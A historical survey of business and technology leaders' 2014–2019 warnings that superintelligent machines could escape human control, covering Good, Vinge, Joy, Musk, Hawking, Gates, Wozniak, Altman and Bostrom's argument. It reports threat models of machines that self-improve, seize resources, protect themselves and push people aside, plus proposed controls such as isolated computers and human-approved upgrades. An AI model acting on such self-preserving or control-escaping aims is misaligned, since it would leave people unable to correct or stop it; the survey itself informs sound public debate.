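# The fear among business and technology leaders in the 2010s that machines would soon out-think people

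## What people feared, and what computers could do then

Between 2014 and 2019, several well-known people in business and technology said publicly that computers might soon reason faster and better than people, and that this could end badly. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was the most persistent. The physicist Stephen Hawking voiced similar worries, as did Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft; Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Others in the industry replied that they were building useful tools of limited scope, that the fear was premature, or that machines more intelligent than people would not be a disaster.

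The shared claim, called "the warning" here, combines four predictions about machines with a judgement about danger. The predictions are that machines will think faster than people, that they will think better, that they will do so across most kinds of intellectual work, and that this will happen within decades at most. Someone can accept any of these predictions and reject the rest, or accept all four without agreeing that the result would be dangerous.

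Electronic computers have beaten people at arithmetic since the 1940s with little alarm, but a whole mind running at high speed is a stranger prospect. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that a year of his thought takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". He kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better than human minds and not just faster. He illustrated the difference with a dog whose mind is sped up until it has lived a thousand years, and which might still never reach a single human insight. He admitted that he could not say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

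Breadth matters just as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was both faster and better than any person at choosing chess moves, and it could do nothing else. Most of the vocabulary of the debate exists to mark differences of this sort:

- *Narrow AI* is a system built for one kind of task, such as Deep Blue or the software that turns speech into text on a phone.
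- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, though definitions vary from author to author. A single program that could take over an accountant's work on Monday and a translator's on Tuesday would be a candidate.
- A *superintelligence* is far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. It would out-argue the best lawyers and also find proofs that had defeated the best mathematicians.
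- An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid, repeated improvement that might follow once a machine can design better machines: a program spends a year designing its successor, the successor needs a month for the next one, and so on.
- An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone poses one. A terrible war from which civilisation recovers does not.

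Every AI system at work in 2014 was narrow. The warning concerned where the research was heading.

### Earlier warnings

The idea was more than sixty years old by then. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines, once begun, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, puts this remark near the start of his timeline of such arguments. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how this might happen. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a capable enough machine could start designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines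 the aim of serving human beings.

Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, those could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

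Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was not mainly sounding an alarm. He also thought someone would probably build it before 2000, but no one did. His guess about the method was better. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the systems that caught executives' attention after 2012 were artificial neural networks.

Vinge took up Good's argument but gave a different date and was more pessimistic. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks of computers and their users, close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He found Good's idea of a docile tool implausible, since such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and he thought physical extinction was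 a possible result.

Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that this could be weak evidence. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been less powerful than a brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, the great change might never come.

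### Bill Joy's essay of 2000

Good and Vinge were academics, so the nearest precedent for Musk and Gates is Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil persuaded him that they were a near-term possibility.

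Machines that out-think people were only part of what Joy feared. He named three technologies whose products might copy themselves: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and robotics. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a robot that builds robots could multiply out of control, and a small group with the right knowledge might start the process.

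Joy, like Vinge, based his timing on hardware. He had expected progress in chips to stall around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, convinced him that it could continue until about 2030. By then, people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought that would probably be enough for an intelligent robot. His argument doesn't address how anyone would write the software, which is an odd omission for such an accomplished programmer. He partly acknowledged this, writing that in all his years of designing software and chips he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine.

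Joy took his picture of how people might lose control from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which Kurzweil had quoted in a book. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until society is so complex and so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. This happens without the machines rebelling or anyone deliberately handing them power. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

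The essay caused a stir. The journalist John Markoff (2000) presented Joy as breaking ranks with a habitually optimistic industry. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post, counted replies from 85 readers in the magazine's July issue. Its author had hoped to see the essay torn apart and was disappointed that most of the letters were favourable. The magazine chose which letters to print and had an interest in showing that its cover story mattered, so the balance is weak evidence of what the industry thought. Who wrote in is better evidence. In Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), Joy's chief executive, Scott McNealy, wrote that given Joy's record "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking about the issues". Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, disagreed, replying that of course new technology had brakes and that he more often wondered where the gas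 pedals were. Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at the University of California, observed that nobody could yet produce a word processor without bugs.

Reactions outside *Wired* ranged from scorn to qualified thanks. In *Joy, to the World*, the writer Virginia Postrel dismissed the essay as "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto". Sid Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership in the United States, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but thought engineers had a professional duty to join the discussion Joy had started.

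The most substantial reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision. They pointed out that enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties had drastically slowed the industry. They expected society to resist the new technologies too, and saw warnings like Joy's as part of that resistance. They also thought futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They said worrying about robots was premature because an "inability to learn in any significant way" crippled the machines, and computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old child.

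Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level AI by 2029 and welcomed the transformation of human life it predicted by 2045. The American author James Barrat feared much the same future in *Our Final Invention* (2013), whose title echoes Good. He described how an AGI might improve itself into a superintelligence, and argued that any sufficiently complex system with goals will tend to protect itself and gather resources. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in the *New Yorker* that existing AI had no such drives, but granted that machines' goals might change as they grew more capable.

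### What changed between 2011 and early 2014

Brown and Duguid had based their case against the robots on machines' weakness at learning. They overstated that weakness even for 2000, when banks were already using software that had learned to read handwritten cheques. Over the next dozen years, learning advanced faster than any other part of AI.

In an ordinary program, a person writes down the steps. To make it find cats in photographs, the programmer must describe in code what a cat looks like, including features such as pointed ears and whiskers, and the program fails when a cat has its back to the camera. To build a learned system, engineers set up a neural network, a long series of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers that start at random values. They feed in a photograph that a person has labelled, and the network produces a guess. A training procedure then measures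 how wrong the guess is, works out for each number whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts them all a little. After many passes through a million photographs, the network can recognise cats without anyone having written a description of one. This method is called deep learning when the network has many layers of calculation.

A learned system can therefore improve with more examples and faster chips, even if its makers understand cats no better than before, which made rapid progress easier to believe in. The makers also cannot find out why the system answers as it does just by reading its millions of numbers, and this made some people uneasy about relying on it.

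In February 2011 an IBM system called Watson beat the two most successful players in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and allusions. Engineers had built much of Watson's language software by hand, but the system had learned from past questions how much weight to give each kind of evidence. It made mistakes that no human champion would make, such as answering "Toronto" in a category about cities in the United States. Still, millions of viewers saw a computer handle everyday English better than the best human contestants, if only within the rules of one game.

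The result that impressed specialists came in 2012 and had a far smaller audience. ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each picture. The best error rate had fallen from about 28% in 2010 to about 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network trained on 1.2 million images. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which didn't use deep learning. Google hired all three researchers within months.

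In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a small London company that had set out to build general intelligence, for a sum that press reports put at $400 million or more. DeepMind had almost no revenue, but it had a research team and a demonstration, published the month before, of a network that learned to play Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. The researchers tried seven games and reported that it beat an expert human player at three. They trained a new network for each game, so one trained on *Breakout* could not play *Pong*. The learning method was general but each network it produced was narrow, and much of the later argument about how near AGI was is about which of those two facts should count for more.

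The purchase also showed businesspeople that one of the richest companies in the world took general intelligence seriously as a goal. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone service Skype, had already invested in DeepMind. In 2012 Tallinn had set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. AI was one of its four main subjects. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of British newspapers, reports that some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

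### Main public events, 2014 to 2019

Nerlich follows many of these events through the British press.

- May 2014: Hawking and three other scientists publish a warning about AI in *The Independent*.
- July 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears.
- August 2014: Musk compares AI with nuclear weapons on Twitter.
- October 2014: Musk speaks about AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
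- December 2014: Hawking repeats his warning in a BBC interview.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, releases an open letter on AI research.
- January 2015: Gates answers a question about AI on the website Reddit.
- February 2015: Altman publishes an essay on machine intelligence.
- March 2015: Wozniak gives an interview to the *Australian Financial Review*.
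- July 2015: More than 1,000 scientists and others call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman and others announce the research organisation OpenAI.
- March 2016: DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- January 2017: A conference at Asilomar, California, draws up principles for AI research.
- July 2017: Musk addresses the governors of the American states, and he and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook quarrel in public over AI.
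- August 2017: Musk and 115 other specialists call for a ban on autonomous weapons.
- October 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games.
- February 2018: Twenty-six experts publish a report on the malicious use of AI.
- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of its text generator GPT-2.
- August 2019: Musk and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, debate AI in Shanghai.

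## The warning: who gave it, when and in what words

Jaan Tallinn had been speaking about the danger since 2012, but the widely reported statements began in May 2014 with an article by four scientists. Several business people who spoke up afterwards cited one of the four, Stephen Hawking. In HuffPost in 2015, James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, found it hard to think of a historical parallel. He counted two founders of the personal computer industry, a "space-age entrepreneur" and "two Nobel prize-winning scientists" who had come forward within a year. He seems to have included Hawking among the Nobel winners, though Hawking never won the prize. The group was unusual, as Barrat said, but its members differed a good deal about when the machines would come and what harm they would do.

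### Stephen Hawking

While the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, *The Independent* ran an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Of the four, only Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had made his career in the field.

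They began by saying that machine intelligence might help people end war, disease and poverty, and that building it would be the biggest event in human history. But it "might also be the last", they added, unless people learned to avoid the dangers. They worried first about weapons that pick their own targets, and then about economic upheaval. They knew of no physical law that would stop machines from eventually computing better than brains do. They pictured such machines "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons that people could not even understand. They wrote that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all".

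They did not name a year. The closest they came was to ask whether people who heard from an alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades would just tell it to call when it got here and promise to leave the lights on. They thought the world was treating AI in much this way, with little serious research on the danger outside a handful of non-profit institutes. They named four, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found.

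Hawking gave his best-known warning in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about the new system he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI that learned to suggest his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The fuller wording in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) is a little milder, because the sentence begins with "I think" and follows a remark about how useful the primitive forms of AI had already been.

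Hawking's reason was that a machine of this kind would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate", while people, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. He again gave no date. The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and was betting that AI would be a force for good. Carpenter thought full AI was a long way off, by which he meant the next few decades, so he and Hawking may have largely agreed about timing. Hawking kept giving such warnings until shortly before his death in March 2018.

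### Elon Musk

Musk's first widely reported remarks came on 17 June 2014, in an interview with the business channel CNBC that Weiss (2014) covered in *Elon Musk: I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe*. The presenters asked about his investment in Vicarious, an AI start-up. Musk said he had invested in it, and earlier in DeepMind, to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" and not to make a return. He saw "potentially a dangerous outcome". A presenter asked what the danger was, and he mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer turns on humanity. When she asked what anyone could do about it, he said "I don't know". *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces part of the interview, including his reply to the idea of escaping to Mars: "The A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly."

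The mention of *Terminator* annoyed some of the forum's readers, who had thought about the subject for longer than most. They complained that it made people imagine an evil genius, an idea sensible listeners would dismiss. Another reader defended Musk, who had added that the people who built the film's computer never expected such an outcome.

By August Musk was recommending Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter. On 3 August he wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The same day he said he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Pasick (2014) reprinted both tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*.

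Musk was more specific in early October. In *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, Geier (2014) quoted him as saying that nobody realised how quickly AI was advancing. He worried about a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function", the measure of success it works to maximise, is harmful to people. His example was a program designed to get rid of spam email that concludes the best way is to get rid of human beings.

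Later that month, at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk used the phrase that people remembered. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was anywhere near ready. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," Musk said, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". The questioner then asked whether this ruled out taking HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to Mars. Musk said that real AI would make HAL look "like a puppy dog".

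Musk hedged in the same answer, though most readers never saw that part. He introduced his claim that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat with "If I had to guess" and qualified it with "probably". He also said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, nevertheless wrote that Musk had issued the warning "in no uncertain terms". When the BBC reported Hawking's interview five weeks later, it quoted Musk on "our biggest existential threat" but left out "If I had to guess".

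None of these remarks includes a timeframe, but Musk gave one in a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge in November 2014. He put the risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most.

On 15 July 2017 Musk addressed the governors of the American states. According to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk replied that "robots will do everything better than us", himself included, and later added "bar nothing". This is the broadest claim any of the speakers made. The transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* shows how much firmer his views on regulation had become since 2014. He argued that governments normally regulate an industry after a series of accidents, a public outcry and years of resistance from companies.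 This had been tolerable with cars, aircraft and drugs because the accidents harmed some people and not society as a whole. But AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", so regulating it after the accidents would be too late. He said companies could not hold back on their own because a competitor that pressed ahead would crush them, and only a regulator could tell all of them to pause at once.

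He told the governors that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". He also said he had "exposure to the most cutting edge AI", a claim his listeners could not check.

In early 2018 Musk tried to distinguish the AI he feared from the AI in ordinary products. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) reports that, after the Harvard psychologist made light of the danger, Musk replied on Twitter that even Pinker did not understand the difference between the narrow AI in a car and general AI. Musk wrote that general AI "literally" has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". No general AI existed in 2018, so the "million times" figure could not have been a measurement.

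He drew the same line between narrow AI and digital superintelligence at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin, Texas, on 11 March. Syrmopoulos reported in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'* that Musk expected narrow AI to eliminate jobs and produce better weapons, but considered only superintelligence a "species-level risk". The headline is Musk's own phrase, though in 2014 he had written "potentially more dangerous". He said that AI "scares the hell out of me" and that its rate of improvement was exponential. According to the festival's own account, *Our Last Innovation?* by Preliasco (2018), his evidence was AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in about 70 hours and then decisively beat the original. Both programs were narrow by Musk's own definition, so he was extrapolating from how fast a machine could overtake people at one task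 to all tasks. He hoped for "symbiosis", perhaps through a direct link between brains and computers.

Musk maintained his position in later years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful language models, and he founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

### Bill Gates

Gates at first doubted that artificial intelligence would arrive soon. In an early interview included in Emerj's catalogue of his statements, *Bill Gates on Artificial Intelligence*, he accepted that it was possible but thought it would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, so Gates meant late this century at the earliest.

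In an interview on the website Medium on 21 January 2015, Bill Gates named two threats. The first was that machines might replace human labour too fast for people to adjust. He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years but thought it could be in 20 to 30. The second, longer-term threat was "strong AI", which might control resources and have goals that conflict with those of human systems. The LessWrong post *Bill Gates: problem of strong AI with conflicting goals "very worthy of study and time"* records that he placed himself "more in the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in what he called the Google camp. Joy was still the obvious name for this position 15 years after his essay in *Wired*. Gates added that he was "certainly not" among those who wanted to stop or slow the work.

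A week later, on 28 January, he took questions from the public on Reddit, and this time the world's press noticed. He said he was concerned about superintelligence. Machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but "a few decades after that" their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not worried.

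The "few decades" therefore begin only once machines are doing much of people's work. If that is the stage he had said a week earlier was 20 to 30 years away, his two answers together point to a date after 2050. Newspapers that grouped him with Musk tended to leave out this detail.

In March 2016 another Reddit user asked Gates whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat that governments should regulate. Gates wrote that he had not seen "any concrete proposal" for how to regulate it. He said he did share their view that "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence" there are dangers of power and eventually of control. Hutt reported the session in *Bill Gates on Reddit* under a headline saying that Gates agreed with Musk and Hawking, but their main fear had been a machine that nobody controls, while Gates was describing one that works perfectly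 well for its owners.

In September 2017 Bill Gates said openly that he and Elon Musk disagreed. He was speaking in a joint interview with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, for *WSJ. Magazine*, which Futurism's *Everyone Has an Opinion* names as the source. Gates said people should not feel that the "so-called control problem" that worried Musk was imminent. VentureBeat's *Bill Gates and Satya Nadella disagree with Elon Musk* (2017) quotes him as saying that people should not panic about it, but should not "blithely ignore the fact that eventually that problem could emerge" either.

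Gates's 2017 statement that the danger was not imminent was mostly consistent with his earlier view that trouble would come some time after 2050. His tone changed more, from surprise in 2015 that others were so calm to reassurance in 2017. In March 2023, *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'* (Mollman, 2023) contrasted Musk's words with Gates's remark that "there's no threat". When the pause letter appeared later that month, Gates opposed it, as he had opposed slowing down in 2015.

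### Steve Wozniak

Wozniak made the claim about speed more plainly than anyone else, and withdrew it sooner. He had long dismissed Kurzweil's forecasts, but in March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that they were coming true. "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question," he said. The blog Afflictor has a long extract from the interview, in *He said he has started to feel a contradictory sense of foreboding*. Wozniak said that people would build devices to take care of everything for them, and that "eventually they'll think faster than us and they'll get rid of the slow humans" so that companies would run more efficiently.

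Hawking worried that biological evolution is too slow, while Wozniak worried that human managers are. Wozniak feared that people would lose their place in business because they slow down the work, even if no one built a weapon and no machine hated them. He did not claim to know what would happen to them next. He said they might be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on", and that the thought of becoming a pet had made him decide to treat his own dog "really nice".

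The newspaper reported that Kurzweil expected machines to out-think people within 30 years. Wozniak gave no timeline of his own, but he thought machines might not get that far because Moore's Law, the pattern by which computers had doubled in speed about every two years, was probably coming to an end.

He also said he agreed with the predictions of "people including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk", so his opinion was not independent. The next day Tegmark, co-author of the *Independent* article, welcomed him in *Wozniak concerned about AI* (Tegmark, 2015) to the "growing group of tech pioneers" who took the matter seriously.

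Wozniak's fear lasted about three months. In June 2015 he told a technology conference in Austin that robots would one day keep people much as people keep dogs, and that this was "actually going to turn out really good for humans". Snyder (2015) reported his reasons in *Apple's co-founder: We're all going to be robots' pets one day*. He expected the machines to be intelligent enough to know they had to preserve nature, which includes people. He also thought they would help people because people were the "gods originally" responsible for them, and that they would not be capable of taking charge for "hundreds of years". "So I got over my fear that we'd be replaced by computers," he said. Around the same time Musk warned the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that a superintelligence would treat people like "pet Labradors".

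Between March and June, Wozniak's estimate of how long machines would take to out-think people grew from about 30 years to several centuries. He cited no new fact about computers to explain the change.

By October 2016 Wozniak had further reasons not to worry about AI, which he gave in an interview for Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*. He said Moore's Law was not going to make machines "smart enough to think really the way a human does". Even a machine that could out-think people would lack the intuition to ask itself what to do next and how to go about it. And if machines did somehow become independent thinkers, they would be humanity's partners "just forever". He had expressed the point about Moore's Law as a hope in the March 2015 interview, but now he treated it as settled. The point about intuition was new and is the most interesting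 of the three, because it concerns the nature of computers, whatever their speed. In early 2018 he was still saying that AI did not scare him.

In March 2023, Wozniak signed the pause letter, seemingly returning to his old position, but he denied that AI frightened him. In *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I.*, Pringle (2023) reports that Wozniak was now worried about criminals. He expected people who already sent spam and stole passwords to use this more powerful tool "for really evil purposes". He said he had signed because "the people I trust were going in this direction", not because of anything he had read about the technology. His signature is therefore weak evidence of what he expected computers to do.

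He signed again in October 2025, this time a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He had not asked for anything like a ban even in March 2015, when he was most afraid.

### Sam Altman

Musk, Gates and Wozniak mostly gave their warnings in answer to questions, but Altman wrote his in two parts on his own blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, from February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

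Altman thought an evil machine less probable than one that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and would wipe people out in pursuit of something else. He compared it to people washing their hands, who bear bacteria no ill will but don't want them to get in the way.

Altman was more careful than Musk about timing. He thought superhuman intelligence was "probably still somewhat far away" and found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether that meant ten years or a hundred. In the second part, he wrote "probably still decades away". The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints both parts. He also gave readers figures to make their own estimate. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, and an average neuron fires five times a second, which makes roughly 500 trillion signals a second. The fastest supercomputer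 of 2015 could already do more than 30 quadrillion calculations a second, about sixty times as many. Nobody knew whether one calculation was enough to imitate one signal, but if it was, only the software was missing.

Altman found the evidence mixed. He conceded that forty years of research had brought little progress on the hardest parts, such as learning and creativity. But neural networks could now caption photographs of complicated scenes, and programs could win video games they had never seen before. Both had done better than he expected, and he was surprised that so few people were impressed. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such a machine would be dangerous and then dismiss it as impossible or far off.

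Altman's second part is the most detailed plan that any of these speakers put forward. He wanted every government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and the United States to do so through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work only on computers cut off from the outside world and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have to operate under rules that forbade it to harm humanity and allowed it to detect rival systems but not to act against them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement such rules. He thanked the people who had read drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

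By December 2015, when Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, Altman was stressing a different safeguard. An interviewer asked him whether giving the technology away would also arm a villain. The Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes his answer. He expected that "many, many AIs" would keep the occasional bad actor in check, as the good majority of people do now, and thought this safer than a single AI far more powerful than anything else. The post objects that Altman and Musk spoke of using a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave or something".

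In 2023 Altman, as head of OpenAI, wrote with two colleagues in *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, because the benefits were so large and the cost fell every year. In September 2024 he thought it might arrive in "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years), as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. By June 2025 he said humanity was "close" to building it, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Superintelligence Predictions Include 'Whole Classes of Jobs' Will Disappear* by Jackson (2025). He now expected superintelligence much sooner than he had in 2015, and wrote about it mainly as something to look forward to.

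### Jaan Tallinn and Clive Sinclair

Tallinn had started before any of the other business figures. In December 2012 he explained the new Cambridge centre to American radio listeners in Marketplace's *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on surviving the rise of the machines* (2012). Huw Price, who co-founded the centre with him, recalled that in his pessimistic moments Tallinn felt he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Tallinn was then about forty, so he must have thought the danger could arrive within his lifetime.

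Tallinn expressed his concern mostly by funding institutions. Chace reports in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* that Tallinn calls the Cambridge centre a "broad-spectrum antibiotic" because it studies many risks, including climate change. In 2014 he helped found the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, which moves faster and concentrates on AI and nuclear weapons. He supported the pause letter that the institute organised in 2023.

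Sinclair, the British inventor on whose cheap ZX Spectrum many people learned to program in the 1980s, predicted that decade that silicon would end "the long monopoly" of carbon-based life as the most intelligent on Earth. Shortly after Hawking's interview, the BBC asked Sinclair what he thought of it. "I agree with him entirely," he said in the BBC's *Syntax era*, adding that once machines rivalled and surpassed human intelligence, it would be "very difficult for us to survive". He went on, "I don't necessarily think it's a bad thing. It's just an inevitability." An extract in Afflictor's *The Lid Of Pandora's Box Is Starting To Open* shows that when the interviewer asked about precautions, Sinclair replied that there was not much anyone could do.

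### How far they disagreed

| Speaker | Main statements | Expected timing | Feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking | May and December 2014 | No year; hinted at a few decades | Machines that redesign themselves, escape control and supersede people |
| Elon Musk | June 2014 to March 2018 | Serious danger within 5 to 10 years (November 2014) | A self-improving superintelligence with harmful goals; human extinction |
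| Bill Gates | January 2015, March 2016, September 2017 | A few decades after machines take on many jobs; "not imminent" in 2017 | Lost work; machines whose goals conflict with people's; a few owners with too much power |
| Steve Wozniak | March and June 2015, October 2016 | About 30 years, then "hundreds of years" | Machines that push slow humans out of companies; from June 2015, none |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 | "Probably still decades away" | An indifferent machine that wipes people out in pursuit of another goal |
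| Jaan Tallinn | From 2012 | No year; possibly within his lifetime | A fatal accident with AI |
| Clive Sinclair | December 2014 | No year; "an inevitability" | The end of humanity, which he did not think necessarily bad |

The seven disagreed most about timing. Musk's shortest estimate was five years and Wozniak's longest was several centuries, though Wozniak gave both a short and a long estimate in the same spring. Hawking, Tallinn and Sinclair named no year. Only Musk had said anything that meant "soon" in the ordinary sense, though a newspaper reader in 2015 could easily conclude that eminent people expected superhuman machines soon.

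The harms they feared are compatible, and Altman worried about nearly all of them. Hawking, Musk and Altman mainly feared a machine that no one could control, but Altman thought the first serious dangers would probably come from people and machines acting together. That is close to what Gates said in 2016 about a few powerful owners, and to Wozniak's fear of criminals in 2023.

The practical disagreement was about whether to slow AI development. In 2015 Altman hoped for rules that would slow down "the bad guys", and by 2017 Musk wanted regulators with the power to make every company pause. Gates had ruled out slowing down from the start. Musk, Wozniak and Tallinn backed the 2023 pause letter, while Gates told Reuters that he did not understand "who they're saying could stop" or why they should. In March 2023 Musk called Gates's understanding of AI "limited", as Pringle (2023) reported in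 *Elon Musk takes a shot at Bill Gates in ongoing feud*.

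## The argument behind the warning

Most of the executives offered a comparison or a prediction and relied on a book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for the reasoning. Musk recommended it in August 2014, and Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Gates said at the Boao Forum in China in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" it, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped to set up. Gates recommended it again in June 2016, in a talk where he called AI "the holy grail", as the World Economic Forum reported in *Bill Gates: These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI*.

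Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had been working on the argument for years. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, fitted all of it into seven pages. Its steps are these:

1. No law of nature limits intelligence to the human level.
2. Machines have advantages over brains in speed, copying and memory, so a machine that matched people in other respects would be well ahead of them.
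3. A machine that was good at research could improve machines, including itself.
4. Ability does not bring good aims with it.
5. People could therefore lose control of machines much more able than they are.

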